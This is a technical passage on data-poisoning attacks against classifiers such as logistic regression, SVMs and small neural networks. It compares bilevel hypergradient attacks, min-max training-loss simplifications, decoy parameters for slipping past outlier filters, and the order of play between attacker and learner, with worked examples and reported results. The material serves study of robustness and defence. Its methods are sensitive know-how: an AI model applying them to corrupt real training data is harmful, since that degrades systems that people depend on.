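*Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (Liao, Dangel and Yu, 2026) keeps the hypergradient formula but replaces the Hessian with an approximation that takes less compute to work with. This approximation, KFAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), ignores interactions between the layers of a network and represents each layer's curvature by two small matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full curvature matrix has $10^{12}$ entries, while the two small matrices have two million in total and are easy to invert.

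To check the accuracy, they used a linear regression with 100 samples, for which they could compute the exact inverse. With 500 parameters, ten steps of conjugate gradient left an error of 7.8%, while KFAC had an error of 0.76%. This test favours KFAC, though, because KFAC's structure exactly matches the Hessian of a linear regression.

Liao and colleagues attacked a logistic regression that classified handwritten digits with 92.34% accuracy, using a poisoning budget of 3%. Total gradient descent ascent lowered the accuracy by 2.78 percentage points. Replacing the Hessian with KFAC increased the drop to 5.40 points and cut the attack's running time from 0.7 hours to 0.4. Flipping labels by a fixed rule lowered accuracy by 1.52 points. They also report gains on small neural networks.

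An approximation therefore did almost twice as much damage as the method it approximates. The earlier attack must have been far from the worst case, and the new one may be too. The damage any such solver achieves is a lower bound on the maximum possible damage.

### Why there is no general exact solution

A hypergradient only gives a direction in which the test loss rises from the current $\delta$. Following it may lead to a local maximum far below the global one, and the way the trained model changes with $\delta$ can create many local maxima. According to *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020), the bilevel problem is generally non-convex even when training is convex.

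The regression shows this on a small scale. Its training loss is a simple parabola in $\theta$, but the attacker's objective has a minimum at $\delta=0$ and rises on both sides. With $\varepsilon=2$, it has two equally good maxima, at $\delta=2$ and $\delta=-2$. An exhaustive search is easy over one number, but with 100 features there can be far too many such choices to try each one.

*Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* notes, citing a 1991 proof, that bilevel problems are NP-hard even when the outer objective is linear and the inner one quadratic. No known algorithm solves every instance of such a problem in time polynomial in its size, though particular cases, like the regression, can still be easy. This hardness explains why solvers such as Solla and Royset's guarantee only a stationary point, and only under further conditions.

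Moreira Costa and colleagues injected samples into the training sets of logistic regressions on eight datasets, giving half the samples each label and choosing their features by optimisation. Because training has a single minimum, they could replace it exactly with the condition that the gradient of the training loss is zero. A local solver with five random starts then found damaging attacks quickly, in under a second for seven of the datasets. Adding 5% more samples to the training set lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on a spam dataset and by 13 on one of counterfeit banknotes, but by only 1.4 on one of breast-cancer biopsies.

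Proving that an attack was the best possible was much harder. Moreira Costa and colleagues rewrote the problem so that its only non-convex parts were products of two variables, and gave a global solver an hour per instance. This produced much tighter upper limits on the damage, but they still say optimality is difficult to prove. They also report that earlier work on ridge regression, a linear model with the same kind of penalty, proved optimality only on toy examples.

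Even a perfect solver would maximise the loss rather than the error rate. On the spam data, raising the budget from 5% to 20% increased the attacker's objective from about 908 to 998, but most of the fall in accuracy had already happened at 5%.

### Do simple heuristics do as well?

An attacker may not need to solve the full problem for simple models. Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Hammer and the Nut* that a heuristic can poison a linear classifier about as well. Their attack, BetaPoisoning, places samples where one class is most common and labels them as another class. The clean and poisoned samples then overlap, so no straight boundary can separate them.

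The attacker estimates the density of the chosen class's validation samples, then builds a poisoned sample as a weighted mixture of randomly chosen samples from that class. Gradient ascent adjusts the weights until the mixture lies in a dense region. For handwritten digits, optimising 15 weights instead of 784 pixels was enough. The attacker never trains the victim model or uses its training set.

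Cinà and colleagues compared it with two bilevel attacks, one on support vector machines and the other on logistic regression. The tasks were to distinguish two digits or two kinds of photograph, with 300 or 400 clean training samples. The table gives the time each attack took to generate enough samples for 20% of the training set, with the stronger of two regularisation settings.

| Victim and task | Bilevel attack | BetaPoisoning |
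|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, digits 4 and 0 | 123 s | 11 s |
| Logistic regression, digits 4 and 0 | 261 s | 11 s |
| Support vector machine, frogs and ships | 116 s | 7 s |
| Logistic regression, frogs and ships | 16,851 s | 9 s |

In the last case, the bilevel attack took 4.7 hours and the heuristic was about 1,900 times faster. The photographs have 3.9 times as many features as the digits, so if time grew with the cube of the number of features, the time for logistic regression would rise about 60-fold. It rose 65-fold, although the number of samples also differed. Cinà and colleagues found that the heuristic did about as much damage as the bilevel attacks, and sometimes more when regularisation was weak.

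This objection is stronger against those solvers than against the bilevel formulation. In a two-dimensional illustration, Cinà and colleagues show that the true optimum for a poisoned sample lies far from the dense region where their heuristic places the sample. If the heuristic still matches the bilevel attacks when adding 75 or 100 samples, it is probably because those attacks rely on local search and do not find the best combination. Judging either attack still requires training the model and measuring its error on clean data, as the outer level describes.

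The heuristic also depends on mislabelling samples. An attacker who can only shift features by a limited amount, with the labels fixed, may be unable to put a mislabelled sample in the middle of the other class. Random search is a simple alternative when the attacker cannot add samples. But in Solla and Royset's regression, it raised the validation error by 2.8, compared with about 8.5 for their solver, and took nine times as long.

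Solvers have also improved since 2021. Liao and colleagues' attack did 3.5 times as much damage to logistic regression as label flipping, though they did not test BetaPoisoning. When they perturbed whole image datasets to make them unlearnable for neural networks, however, a simpler method that skips the bilevel problem was faster and more damaging than theirs.

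## Replacing test loss with training loss: the min-max simplification

The hypergradient is expensive because the attacker and the learner optimise different losses. The min-max simplification gives both of them the learner's loss:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \min_\theta\ g(\delta,\theta)$$

Liu and colleagues designed their black-box method to solve this problem. The attacker now judges a perturbation by the learner's final training loss on the partly corrupted data. The formula includes neither test loss nor validation loss, so the attacker needs no held-out data. However, even a perfect solution only gives the perturbation that leaves the highest training loss, which is not necessarily the one that raises test loss the most.

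In the small regression, where the attacker shifts 15% of the inputs by $\delta$, the poisoned training loss after training is $\rho\delta^2/(1+\rho\delta^2)$, and the clean loss is its square. Any shift that raises one therefore also raises the other, but in most problems the two aims do not coincide so neatly.

### Why training loss might stand in for test loss

Steinhardt and colleagues justify the substitution, as part of their bound on the damage, for an attacker who injects samples. For one who perturbs a fraction $\rho$ of the existing samples, the same argument gives, for any $\theta$,

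$$L(\theta)\ \approx\ \frac{1}{n-n'}\sum_{i\ \text{clean}}\ell(\theta;z_i,t_i)\ \le\ \frac{1}{1-\rho}\,g(\delta,\theta)$$

The sum covers the $n-n'$ samples that the attacker leaves alone. Training picks the $\theta$ that minimises $g$, so the worst perturbation satisfies

$$\max_\delta L\big(\theta^*(\delta)\big)\ \lesssim\ \frac{1}{1-\rho}\ \max_\delta\min_\theta g(\delta,\theta)$$

The factor $1/(1-\rho)$ is needed because clean samples make up only part of the average in $g$. It is 1.18 when $\rho$ is 15%. Koh and colleagues include the equivalent factor for injected samples, which is 1.03 at their 3% budget. Without the factor, the inequality can fail. When the attacker moved one of the three samples in the logistic regression example, the training loss was 0.68 but the test loss was 0.79. Dividing 0.68 by $1-\rho = 2/3$ gives a valid bound of 1.02.

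The argument requires that the test loss is close to the clean training loss, that no sample has a negative loss, and that the learner minimises $g$.

Test loss is close to clean training loss when the model has little room to overfit. Steinhardt and colleagues cite a standard result for linear models with a logistic or hinge loss (the hinge loss is the one that support vector machines use). If the parameter vector has length at most $B$, the feature vectors have length at most $R$, and there are $n$ clean samples, then with probability $1-\eta$ the two losses differ by no more than

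$$BR\left(\sqrt{\frac{4}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\eta)}{2n}}\right)$$

This holds for every $\theta$ at once, which is essential because an attacker could otherwise steer training towards parameters that fit the clean training samples but nothing else. With $BR=1$, there is a 95% probability that the gap is at most 0.32 for 100 samples and 0.03 for 13,000.

In practice $BR$ can be much larger than 1. In the synthetic test of Liu and colleagues, 595 clean samples remain and a typical feature vector has a length of 10. The logistic loss at $\theta=0$ is 0.693 for any data, so the penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$ at the trained $\theta$ cannot exceed 0.693. With $\lambda=0.001$, the length of $\theta$ is therefore at most about 26. The formula then allows a gap of about 35, which is too large to be a useful guarantee, because a model that always answers 0.5 has a loss of only 0.693. The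 real gap is probably far smaller, but the theorem does not prove this.

The premise also fails if the test data come from a different distribution, so Koh and colleagues restrict their min-max attack to indiscriminate poisoning. The premise can fail, too, if the attacker chooses which samples to corrupt. For instance, an attacker who corrupts every example of a rare class leaves clean samples that no longer represent the test data.

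Stronger regularisation narrows the gap between the two losses, but it does not necessarily protect the learner. Koh and colleagues kept their attacks on a spam filter fixed and varied the filter's regularisation a hundredfold. When a defence removed distant samples, stronger regularisation generally raised test error. They infer that the attacks did not work by exploiting overfitting. A heavily regularised model is less able to fit both the clean and the poisoned samples, so it fits the clean ones less well.

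The requirement that losses be non-negative is the safest of the three, because logistic, hinge and squared losses always meet it. But the resulting bound on the clean loss can be loose. In the regression at $\delta=2$, the poisoned samples are 15% of the data and contribute 0.256 of the training loss of 0.375. The bound is $0.375/0.85=0.44$, about three times the true clean loss of 0.141. Regularisation loosens the bound further because $g$ includes the penalty, which makes up 0.022 of the 0.031 for the three-sample model on untouched data.

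The bound is tight when the learner fits the poisoned samples well. Steinhardt and colleagues observed this on two image datasets, with a defence that used the true class averages to remove outliers. Except when there were very few poisoned samples, the model fitted them almost perfectly, and the clean loss nearly reached the bound.

Finally, the learner has to reach the minimum of $g$. A logistic regression trained to convergence does, but a neural network may stop at a local minimum with a higher loss, and $\min_\theta g$ then understates the loss of the trained model. Steinhardt and colleagues say their upper bounds would not be valid for non-convex losses, because an attacker could try to trap the learner in a bad local minimum. A learner who filters the data first minimises a different sum, and their argument covers this case only if the filter discards few clean samples that matter.

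### An upper bound is not a recipe

Even if every premise holds, the inequality is more useful to the defender than to the attacker. If the maximum of $g$ is small, no permitted attack can do much damage. If it is large, an attacker who looks only at $g$ cannot tell whether the test loss is also large or the bound is loose.

Attacking the training loss can still be reasonable because, with a convex loss, an attacker can solve the simplified problem well, whereas a search on the test loss may get stuck. Steinhardt and colleagues compared the two approaches on image data, using the attack that their bound calculation produces as a by-product. It raised the test loss more than gradient steps on the test loss itself did, apparently because the gradient attack had stopped at a local optimum. At least for linear models, then, a good solution to the simplified problem can do more damage than a poor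 solution to the original one. Their attack also raised a sentiment classifier's test error from 12% to 23% with 3% poisoned data.

### A gradient without the inverse Hessian

The simplification also makes gradients much cheaper. Let $v(\delta)=\min_\theta g(\delta,\theta)$ be the training loss that remains after training on data perturbed by $\delta$. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla v(\delta)=\nabla_\delta\, g+\Big(\frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial\delta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\theta\, g$$

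with both gradients evaluated at the trained parameters. The expensive part is $\partial\theta^*/\partial\delta$, the learner's response, which requires the inverse Hessian. But training ends where $\nabla_\theta g=0$, so the whole second term vanishes. The attacker can treat $\theta$ as fixed and differentiate $g$ with respect to $\delta$ alone. In the bilevel problem, the corresponding factor is $\nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}$, which is generally not zero because the learner never minimised the validation loss.

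Danskin's theorem, from 1966, makes this precise without assuming that $\theta^*$ changes smoothly. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states it for a maximum, and reversing the signs gives the version for a minimum. Suppose that $g$ is continuous, that its derivative with respect to $\delta$ is continuous, and that $\theta$ ranges over a closed and bounded set. Then $v$ has a slope in every direction $d$, namely

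$$v'(\delta;d)=\min_{\theta\in\Theta^*(\delta)}\ \nabla_\delta\, g(\delta,\theta)^{\top}d$$

where $\Theta^*(\delta)$ contains all the values of $\theta$ that minimise $g$. If there is only one, the gradient of $v$ is $\nabla_\delta g$ at that $\theta$. The theorem does not require $g$ to be convex. Logistic regression with $\lambda>0$ satisfies its conditions, because the trained parameters always lie within the length limit derived above.

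In the regression at $\delta=2$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial\delta}=2\rho\,\delta\,(\theta^*)^2=2\times0.15\times2\times0.625^2=0.234$$

Moving $\delta$ to 2.1 should therefore add 0.0234 to the training loss, and retraining the model gives an actual increase of 0.0231. The hypergradient at the same point was 0.176. It differs from the slope of the training loss because it is the slope of the test loss, but here both slopes have the same sign.

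Koh and colleagues measured how long their attacks took to raise a spam filter's test error from 3% to 17% with 3% poisoned data. The influence-function attack, which uses the inverse Hessian, took 286 minutes using a graphics processor. Their improved min-max attack took 28 minutes without one.

The shortcut assumes, among other things, that $\theta$ is fully trained, and an attacker can easily violate this condition. If the learner in the regression is still at the clean value $\theta=1$ when $\delta=2$, the formula gives 0.6 instead of 0.234, which is too large but has the right sign. In other problems the direction may be useless, as *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows with a one-parameter network. There the roles are reversed, and an inner adversary picks an input $x'$ between $-1$ and 1 to maximise $\max(\theta x',0)^2$. At $\theta=1$, the correct choice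 is $x'=1$, which gives a slope of 2 in $\theta$. If the adversary's search stops at a negative $x'$, the slope is zero and gives the outer player no direction in which to change $\theta$.

The theorem also fails if the outer player's move changes which values the inner player may choose. *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (2021) gives an example in which the inner player maximises $-y^2+y+2x+2$ subject to $x+y\ge0$. The theorem's formula always gives a slope of 2 in $x$, but at $x=-1$ the true slope is 3, because raising $x$ also loosens the constraint. Ordinary training has no such constraint, but training a hard-margin support vector machine does, because it finds the shortest $\theta$ that classifies every training sample correctly by a set margin. The objective, $\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$, does not contain $\delta$, so the formula would give a gradient of zero even where moving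 a sample changes the trained model.

### When the min-max attacker prefers a harmless attack

An artificial example shows how far the two losses can diverge. Every clean sample is 0, and the learner estimates their mean, $m$, by minimising the average squared error. The attacker controls 10% of the samples and can move each of them up or down by as much as 2.

| Attack | Estimated mean | Training loss | Test loss |
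|---|---|---|---|
| Half move up, half move down | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| All move up | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

Moving the samples in opposite directions leaves the learner's estimate correct because the shifts cancel out, and the training loss is 0.40. Moving them all up pulls the estimate up too, but the learner then fits the samples slightly better, so the training loss is only 0.36. The min-max attacker maximizes training loss, so it chooses the first attack even though that attack does no harm.

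The reason is visible in the algebra. If sample $i$ moves by $\delta_i$, the training loss at the estimated mean is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i^2-m^2$$

and $m^2$ is the test loss. For given distances, the attacker loses one unit of training loss for every unit of test loss gained. Solving the problem more thoroughly makes this worse. By Danskin's theorem, the slope with respect to $\delta_i$ is $2(\delta_i-m)/n$, so gradient steps push every corrupted sample away from the mean. An attacker who starts from small random shifts sends about half the samples each way. An attacker who happens to start with all of them up gets stuck there, at a lower training loss, and does more damage.

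Giving all the corrupted samples the same $\delta$, as Liu and colleagues do, removes the conflict in this example. The training loss becomes $0.09\,\delta^2$ and the test loss $0.01\,\delta^2$, so both are highest at $\delta=\pm2$. The harmless attack had the higher training loss only because it could move samples in opposite directions, which a shared $\delta$ rules out.

However, a shared vector does not always solve the problem. Suppose that in the regression all the corrupted samples have input $+1$ and label 1, instead of being split between the two inputs. The attacker still controls 15% of the data and may shift the inputs by up to 2.

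| Shift $\delta$ | Corrupted input | Trained $\theta$ | Training loss | Clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-2$ | $-1$ | 0.700 | 0.510 | 0.090 |
| $+2$ | $3$ | 0.591 | 0.232 | 0.167 |

The min-max attacker shifts the inputs down, although shifting them up would do almost twice the damage. An input of $-1$ with label 1 contradicts the clean samples, so most of its loss remains after training. The learner can partly fit an input of 3 with label 1 by lowering $\theta$, but this moves it further from the right answer. If Liu and colleagues corrupt a random mixture of samples, their experiment is closer to the symmetric version of the regression, in which the two losses agree. But that agreement is a property of the regression, and the min-max formula does not ensure it for their data.

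### Decoy parameters

Koh and colleagues found the same weakness in the original min-max attack, which repeatedly adds the permitted sample with the highest loss and then updates the model. When the poisoned fraction is small, the attack may pick samples that the learner is better off ignoring. The poisoned samples also keep a high loss, so a defender can filter them out by removing the samples that the trained model fits worst.

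Their repair reuses the high-error decoy parameters, $\theta_{\text{decoy}}$, from their other attack. To find some, they collect test samples that the clean model fits poorly, flip their labels, add several copies of each to the training data and train a model on the result. They repeat this with different thresholds and numbers of copies, which gave 48 usable candidates for one spam dataset. The attack then accepts a poisoned sample only if

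$$\ell(\theta_{\text{decoy}};z,t)\le\tau$$

Among the samples that pass, the attack still adds the one with the highest loss under the current model. Such a sample has low loss under the decoy but high loss under the current model, so training on it tends to move the model towards the decoy. As the model gets closer, the loss on the poisoned samples falls, and the filter no longer flags them.

The same repair works on the mean-estimation example, with 0.2 as the decoy. A sample at 2 has a loss of 3.24 under the decoy, and one at $-2$ has a loss of 4.84. Setting $\tau$ to 3.24 allows samples to move up by 2 but down by only 1.6. The min-max attacker then does best by moving them all up, which is the harmful attack. With $\tau=4$, however, samples can move down by 1.8, and the attacker prefers a mixture with a test loss of only 0.01. Koh and colleagues used $\tau=0.25$ throughout and report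 that their results were fairly robust to the choice of $\tau$.

On the spam dataset, the original attack raised the test error from 3% to 10.0% when the defender removed high-loss samples. With decoys, the min-max attack raised it to at least 23.7% against each of five defences. This comparison does not separate the two benefits of decoys, because a filter that catches the original attack's samples also prevents any damage they would have done.

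Decoys work by reintroducing the test loss, because before the min-max search begins, the attacker has to know which parameters would perform badly on test data.

### Tests on neural networks

Lu and colleagues tested directly whether the choice of loss matters. They added 3% poisoned samples to MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, and set aside 30% of the training images for validation. The victims were a logistic regression, a three-layer network and a small convolutional network, a type designed for images. The network that generated the poisoned images kept the original labels and took one step for every 20 steps of the victim. Afterwards, they trained each victim from scratch on the clean and poisoned data together.

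The attacker raised the validation loss in the non-zero-sum version and the victim's own training loss in the zero-sum version. The experiments also included the min-max attacks of Steinhardt and Koh, the second of which uses decoys. The table gives the drop in test accuracy in percentage points, so a negative number means accuracy improved.

| Victim (clean accuracy) | Non-zero-sum | Zero-sum | Min-max | Min-max with decoys |
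|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (92.35%) | 2.79 | 0.02 | 2.55 | 2.79 |
| Three-layer network (98.04%) | 1.50 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.22 |
| Convolutional network (99.13%) | 1.11 | −0.42 | −0.42 | 0.06 |

Raising the training loss did not harm either neural network. The convolutional network improved, from 87 test errors to 45. The poisoned images may have served as useful extra training examples, since they carried correct labels in the zero-sum version, but this is a guess.

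The zero-sum and min-max columns are identical to two decimal places for both networks. They probably come from the same runs, so they should count as one result. For logistic regression the columns differ greatly, which makes the simplification harder to judge. Both attacks raise the training loss, but the min-max attack lowered the victim's accuracy by 2.55 points and the zero-sum attack hardly lowered it at all. The min-max attack can choose its labels, whereas the zero-sum attack kept the correct ones, and the two also search in different ways. The shared loss alone therefore cannot explain why the zero-sum attack failed on logistic regression.

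The simplification also didn't save much time in these tests. The min-max attack took 63 hours on the convolutional network, compared with 75 for the non-zero-sum attack. The min-max attack generates its samples one at a time, which may have offset much of the time it saved by avoiding the Hessian.

Decoys helped only slightly on the networks. Lu and colleagues attribute this to making the decoys by label flipping, which barely affects neural networks. When they added as many mislabelled images as there were clean ones, accuracy fell by 0.1 points on the three-layer network and 0.07 on the convolutional one. A model trained on such data still does well on test data, so it makes a poor decoy.

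The attack is much more effective when the attacker perturbs every training image, leaving the learner no clean samples. Lu and colleagues used the zero-sum version to make all of CIFAR-10 unlearnable, and the accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard image network, fell from 94.95% to 16.65%. When they perturbed 80% of the images, accuracy was still 85.77%. They did not explicitly limit the size of the perturbation, so it may have been noticeable.

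The inequality between test loss and training loss gives no support in this case, because the factor $1/(1-\rho)$ is infinite when $\rho$ is 100%. An attacker can do about as well by lowering the training loss instead. Error-minimising noise, which makes the training images as easy to fit as possible, reduced ResNet-18's test accuracy to 19.93% in the same comparison. Similarly, in the mean-estimation example, an attacker who controls all the data can move every sample up by 2, which gives the learner a training loss of zero and a test loss of 4.

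## Who moves first: the order of max and min

In data poisoning, the attacker first chooses $\delta$, and the learner then chooses $\theta$. The formula $\max_\delta\min_\theta g(\delta,\theta)$ expresses this order because the player who controls the outer variable moves first.

Robust training, also known as adversarial training, reverses the order. It prepares a model for evasion attacks, which come after training, so the learner moves first and the problem is $\min_\theta\max_\delta g(\delta,\theta)$. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) uses adversarial training as an example of a sequential game, where the second player observes the first player's move. Even with the same loss function and the same limits on $\delta$, the two orders can give different loss values and different models.

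### Weak duality

In a zero-sum game, moving second is never a disadvantage. The loss is therefore at least as high when the attacker moves second:

$$\max_\delta\min_\theta g(\delta,\theta)\ \le\ \min_\theta\max_\delta g(\delta,\theta)$$

To see why, take any perturbation $\delta'$ and any parameters $\theta'$. A model trained on data perturbed by $\delta'$ fits them at least as well as $\theta'$ does, and the worst perturbation for $\theta'$ gives at least as high a loss as $\delta'$:

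$$\min_\theta g(\delta',\theta)\ \le\ g(\delta',\theta')\ \le\ \max_\delta g(\delta,\theta')$$

This holds for every pair, including the $\delta'$ that makes the left side largest and the $\theta'$ that makes the right side smallest. The resulting inequality, known as *weak duality*, requires no assumptions about the shape of $g$. The difference between its two sides is the *duality gap*.

By Sion's minimax theorem (1958), the gap is zero if $g$ is continuous, convex in $\theta$ and concave in $\delta$, and both variables range over convex sets, at least one of them closed and bounded. Linear models with a logistic, hinge or squared loss satisfy the condition on $\theta$, but their losses are also convex in $\delta$, so the theorem does not apply. If the loss were concave in $\delta$, the average of two perturbations would produce at least the average of their losses. With these models, the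 attacker generally does better with extreme perturbations than with averages of them.

The gap can be zero even when the theorem does not apply. In the small regression, where the attacker shifts 15% of the inputs by up to 2, both orders give a training loss of 0.375. The largest shift raises the loss most for every $\theta$, so the attacker gains nothing from seeing the model first. The gap can be positive only if the attacker's best move depends on the model.

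### The mean-estimation example in both orders

The attacker's best move does depend on the model in the example where the learner estimates the mean of samples that are all 0. The attacker controls 10% of them and, in this version, must move them all by the same $\delta$, between $-2$ and 2. The training loss is

$$g(\delta,m)=0.9\,m^2+0.1\,(\delta-m)^2$$

As before, an attacker who moves first chooses $\delta=2$ or $\delta=-2$, which gives a loss of 0.36 and an estimate that is wrong by 0.2.

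If the learner moves first, the attacker sees $m$ and moves the corrupted samples to whichever end of the range is farther away. The learner then faces a loss of

$$\max_\delta g(\delta,m)=0.9\,m^2+0.1\,(2+|m|)^2=m^2+0.4\,|m|+0.4$$

This is smallest at $m=0$, where it equals 0.40.

| Who moves first | Corrupted samples | Estimated mean | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | All move together | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
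| Learner | All move together | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Attacker | Half up, half down | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |

The duality gap with a shared $\delta$ is $0.40-0.36=0.04$, which is how much the learner can lower its training loss by seeing the data before choosing its estimate. It lowers this loss by moving its estimate towards the corrupted samples, which causes the test loss, so the order with the lower training loss is the one that harms the user.

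With a shared $\delta$, this game has no *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of moves that neither player would want to change alone. If the samples are at 2, the learner prefers $m=0.2$. But at $m=0.2$ the attacker would prefer the samples at $-2$, and the learner would then switch to $-0.2$. A real poisoning attacker cannot move the samples in response to $m$, because the learner trains only after the data are final.

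### Splitting the samples as a mixed strategy

The gap closes if the attacker can move half the corrupted samples up and half down. Game theory explains this through *mixed strategies*, in which a player chooses among moves at random.

Suppose the attacker tosses a coin to choose between $\delta=2$ and $\delta=-2$, and the learner has to choose $m$ before seeing the result. The expected training loss is

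$$0.9\,m^2+0.1\cdot\tfrac12\big[(2-m)^2+(2+m)^2\big]=m^2+0.4$$

The learner's best choice is now $m=0$, with an expected loss of 0.40. In real poisoning, however, the coin would not help the attacker, because the learner trains on the actual data. It effectively sees the result of the toss and brings the loss back down to 0.36.

Splitting the samples avoids this problem. The training loss is an average over samples, so moving half of them each way gives exactly the expected loss under the coin toss. Even a learner that sees every sample cannot get the loss below 0.40.

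Jin and colleagues cite Irving Glicksberg's 1952 theorem that the order makes no difference when both players can use mixed strategies. The theorem requires only that the loss be continuous and the sets of moves be closed and bounded. They also show that the first player can approximate the best mixed strategy by averaging over a finite number of ordinary moves. The number their proof requires grows with the dimension of the opponent's variable and, apart from a logarithmic factor, with the inverse square of the permitted error. For a poisoning attacker, the opponent's variable is $\theta$, so a model with more parameters may require more distinct perturbations, although two are enough in the mean-estimation example.

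Splitting matches randomising exactly in this example because all the corrupted samples start at 0. Real samples have different features and labels, so the same shift affects each one differently. An attacker who injects samples avoids this problem because they can place each sample anywhere in the feasible set.

### An upper bound and an attack from one calculation

Steinhardt and colleagues used the reversed order to calculate how much damage injected samples could do. Their attacker moves first, and has to choose all $n'$ poisoned samples while anticipating how the learner will fit them. Swapping max and min gives an upper bound that is much easier to compute. For $n$ clean samples and a feasible set $\mathcal F$, the bound at any fixed $\theta$ is

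$$U(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;z_i,t_i)+\frac{n'}{n}\max_{(z,t)\in\mathcal F}\ell(\theta;z,t)$$

Only one poisoned sample appears in the formula. Once $\theta$ is fixed, the samples no longer interact through training, so the attacker does best by putting all $n'$ of them at the single worst point. If the loss is convex in $\theta$, so is $U$, even when the feasible set is a list of separate points.

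The algorithm minimises $U$ in $n'$ rounds, starting from $\theta=0$. Each round has three steps:

1. Find the permitted sample with the highest loss under the current $\theta$ and add it to the attack.
2. Compute $U(\theta)$ and keep the smallest value found so far, $U^*$.
3. Move $\theta$ a small step to reduce the loss on the clean data and the new sample, with the weights they have in $U$.

At the end, $U^*$ is an upper bound on the maximum training loss that a permitted attack could cause. The collected samples form one such attack, so the training loss of a model trained on them together with the clean data is a lower bound on that maximum.

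How close they are depends on the *regret* of the updates, a notion from online learning. Regret is the learner's total loss over the rounds minus the total loss of the best single $\theta$ chosen in hindsight. In each round the learner's loss is $U(\theta)$, so its average is at least $U^*$. The best single $\theta$ has an average loss equal to the training loss on the clean data plus the collected samples. Subtracting one from the other gives

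$$U^*-\min_\theta\frac1n\Big[\sum_{\text{clean}}\ell+\sum_{\text{collected}}\ell\Big]\ \le\ \frac{\text{Regret}(n')}{n'}$$

With suitable step sizes, the right side, which bounds the gap, shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n'}$ as the number of poisoned samples $n'$ grows. This result requires that the attacker can spread samples over different points, as in a mixed strategy. It does not extend to a shared $\delta$, for which the gap in the mean-estimation example stays at 0.04 however many samples there are.

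Applying the same procedure to that example without the shared $\delta$ shows what the gap measures. At $m=0$, the samples 2 and $-2$ are equally bad, and $U=0.40$. Suppose the algorithm picks 2. With a step size of 0.25, the estimate rises to 0.1, so $-2$ becomes the worst sample. Adding it moves the estimate to $-0.05$, which makes 2 the worst sample again. The algorithm keeps alternating, so after an even number of rounds it has added equal numbers of each. Retraining on this attack gives a training loss of 0.40, which equals $U^*$.

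The gap between the two bounds is zero, so no attack can leave a higher training loss than the candidate attack, yet the candidate does not raise the test loss. The gap limits how far the candidate can fall short of the best attack in training loss, but not in test loss.

Steinhardt and colleagues tested a learner that removed outliers using the true class averages. On two image datasets, one of handwritten 1s and 7s and the other of dogs and fish, the candidate attack reached the upper bound, which stayed below 0.1 even with 30% poisoned data. This limited the error rate to 7% on the digits and 10% on the animals, and the attacks they ran never raised it above 4%.

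On two text datasets, the bounds were far apart. Word counts in a valid poisoned sample must be whole numbers. The upper bound left out this requirement, while the attack had to meet it by using an approximate solver or rounding. A large computed gap can therefore come from such approximations, and does not prove that the order of play matters.

The guarantee that the gap shrinks also fails if the learner computes its outlier filter from the poisoned data. The attack then changes which samples the filter accepts, and a mixture of two permitted attacks may not be permitted. Weak duality still gives an upper bound on the loss, but the candidate attack may cause a loss well below it.

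### Two meanings of "min over x, max over y"

Liu and colleagues state their poisoning problem with the attacker first, then rewrite it to fit an algorithm that minimises over the outer variable:

$$\max_\delta\min_\theta g(\delta,\theta)\;=\;-\min_\delta\max_\theta\big[-g(\delta,\theta)\big]$$

The attacker still moves first because $\delta$ is still on the outside, although this looks like the order used in robust training. Only the sign of the loss has changed. In the mean-estimation example, the rewritten problem has a value of $-0.36$ and the same solution, $\delta=\pm2$, with the same wrong estimate.

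Shi and Luo (2026), in *Nonsmooth Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*, also minimise over $x$ and maximise over $y$ in an experiment they describe as a poisoning attack. However, their $x$ is the model and their $y$ is the perturbation, and they do not reverse the sign of the loss. The learner therefore moves first. In this reference's notation, they minimise

$$\Phi(\theta)=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}g(\delta,\theta)$$

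For a fixed model, $\Phi$ is the highest training loss an attacker could cause by applying a shared shift to the corrupted samples after training. Minimising $\Phi$ is robust training against that shift, so it produces a hardened model rather than a poisoned dataset. In the mean-estimation example, a learner that starts at $m=0.2$ has $\Phi=0.52$. Minimising $\Phi$ moves the learner to $m=0$, where $\Phi=0.40$, and lowers the test loss from 0.04 to zero.

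Shi and Luo plot $\Phi$ against the number of loss queries and report that their algorithms converge. A falling curve means the learner is getting better at withstanding the attacker. To show that poisoning works, they would have to fix a perturbation, retrain an ordinary model on the perturbed data, and find that its test loss had risen. By weak duality, though, each of their values of $\Phi$ is an upper bound on the training loss that an attacker who moves first could force on the learner.

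Reversing the order also affects which theory applies. Shi and Luo's convergence results assume that the loss is concave in the perturbation, but the hinge loss in their experiment is convex in the perturbation. Liu and colleagues' version puts the attacker on the outside, so the inner maximisation is over $\theta$, and $-g$ is strongly concave in $\theta$ for a convex loss with a squared penalty.

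For a linear model, the inner problem in $\Phi$ can be solved without an iterative algorithm. A shared $\delta$ affects the predictions only through the number $\delta^\top\theta$, and the loss is convex in that number, so the loss is largest at one end of its range. The attacker therefore only has to compare two perturbations, $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta)$ and $-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta)$.

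### The order of play on handwritten digits

Lu and colleagues tested both orders on MNIST with 3% poisoned data. They used the non-zero-sum version of their attack, so weak duality does not apply. The table gives the drop in test accuracy in percentage points.

| Victim | Attacker leads | Learner leads |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 2.56 |
| Three-layer network | 1.50 | 1.06 |
| Convolutional network | 1.11 | 0.47 |

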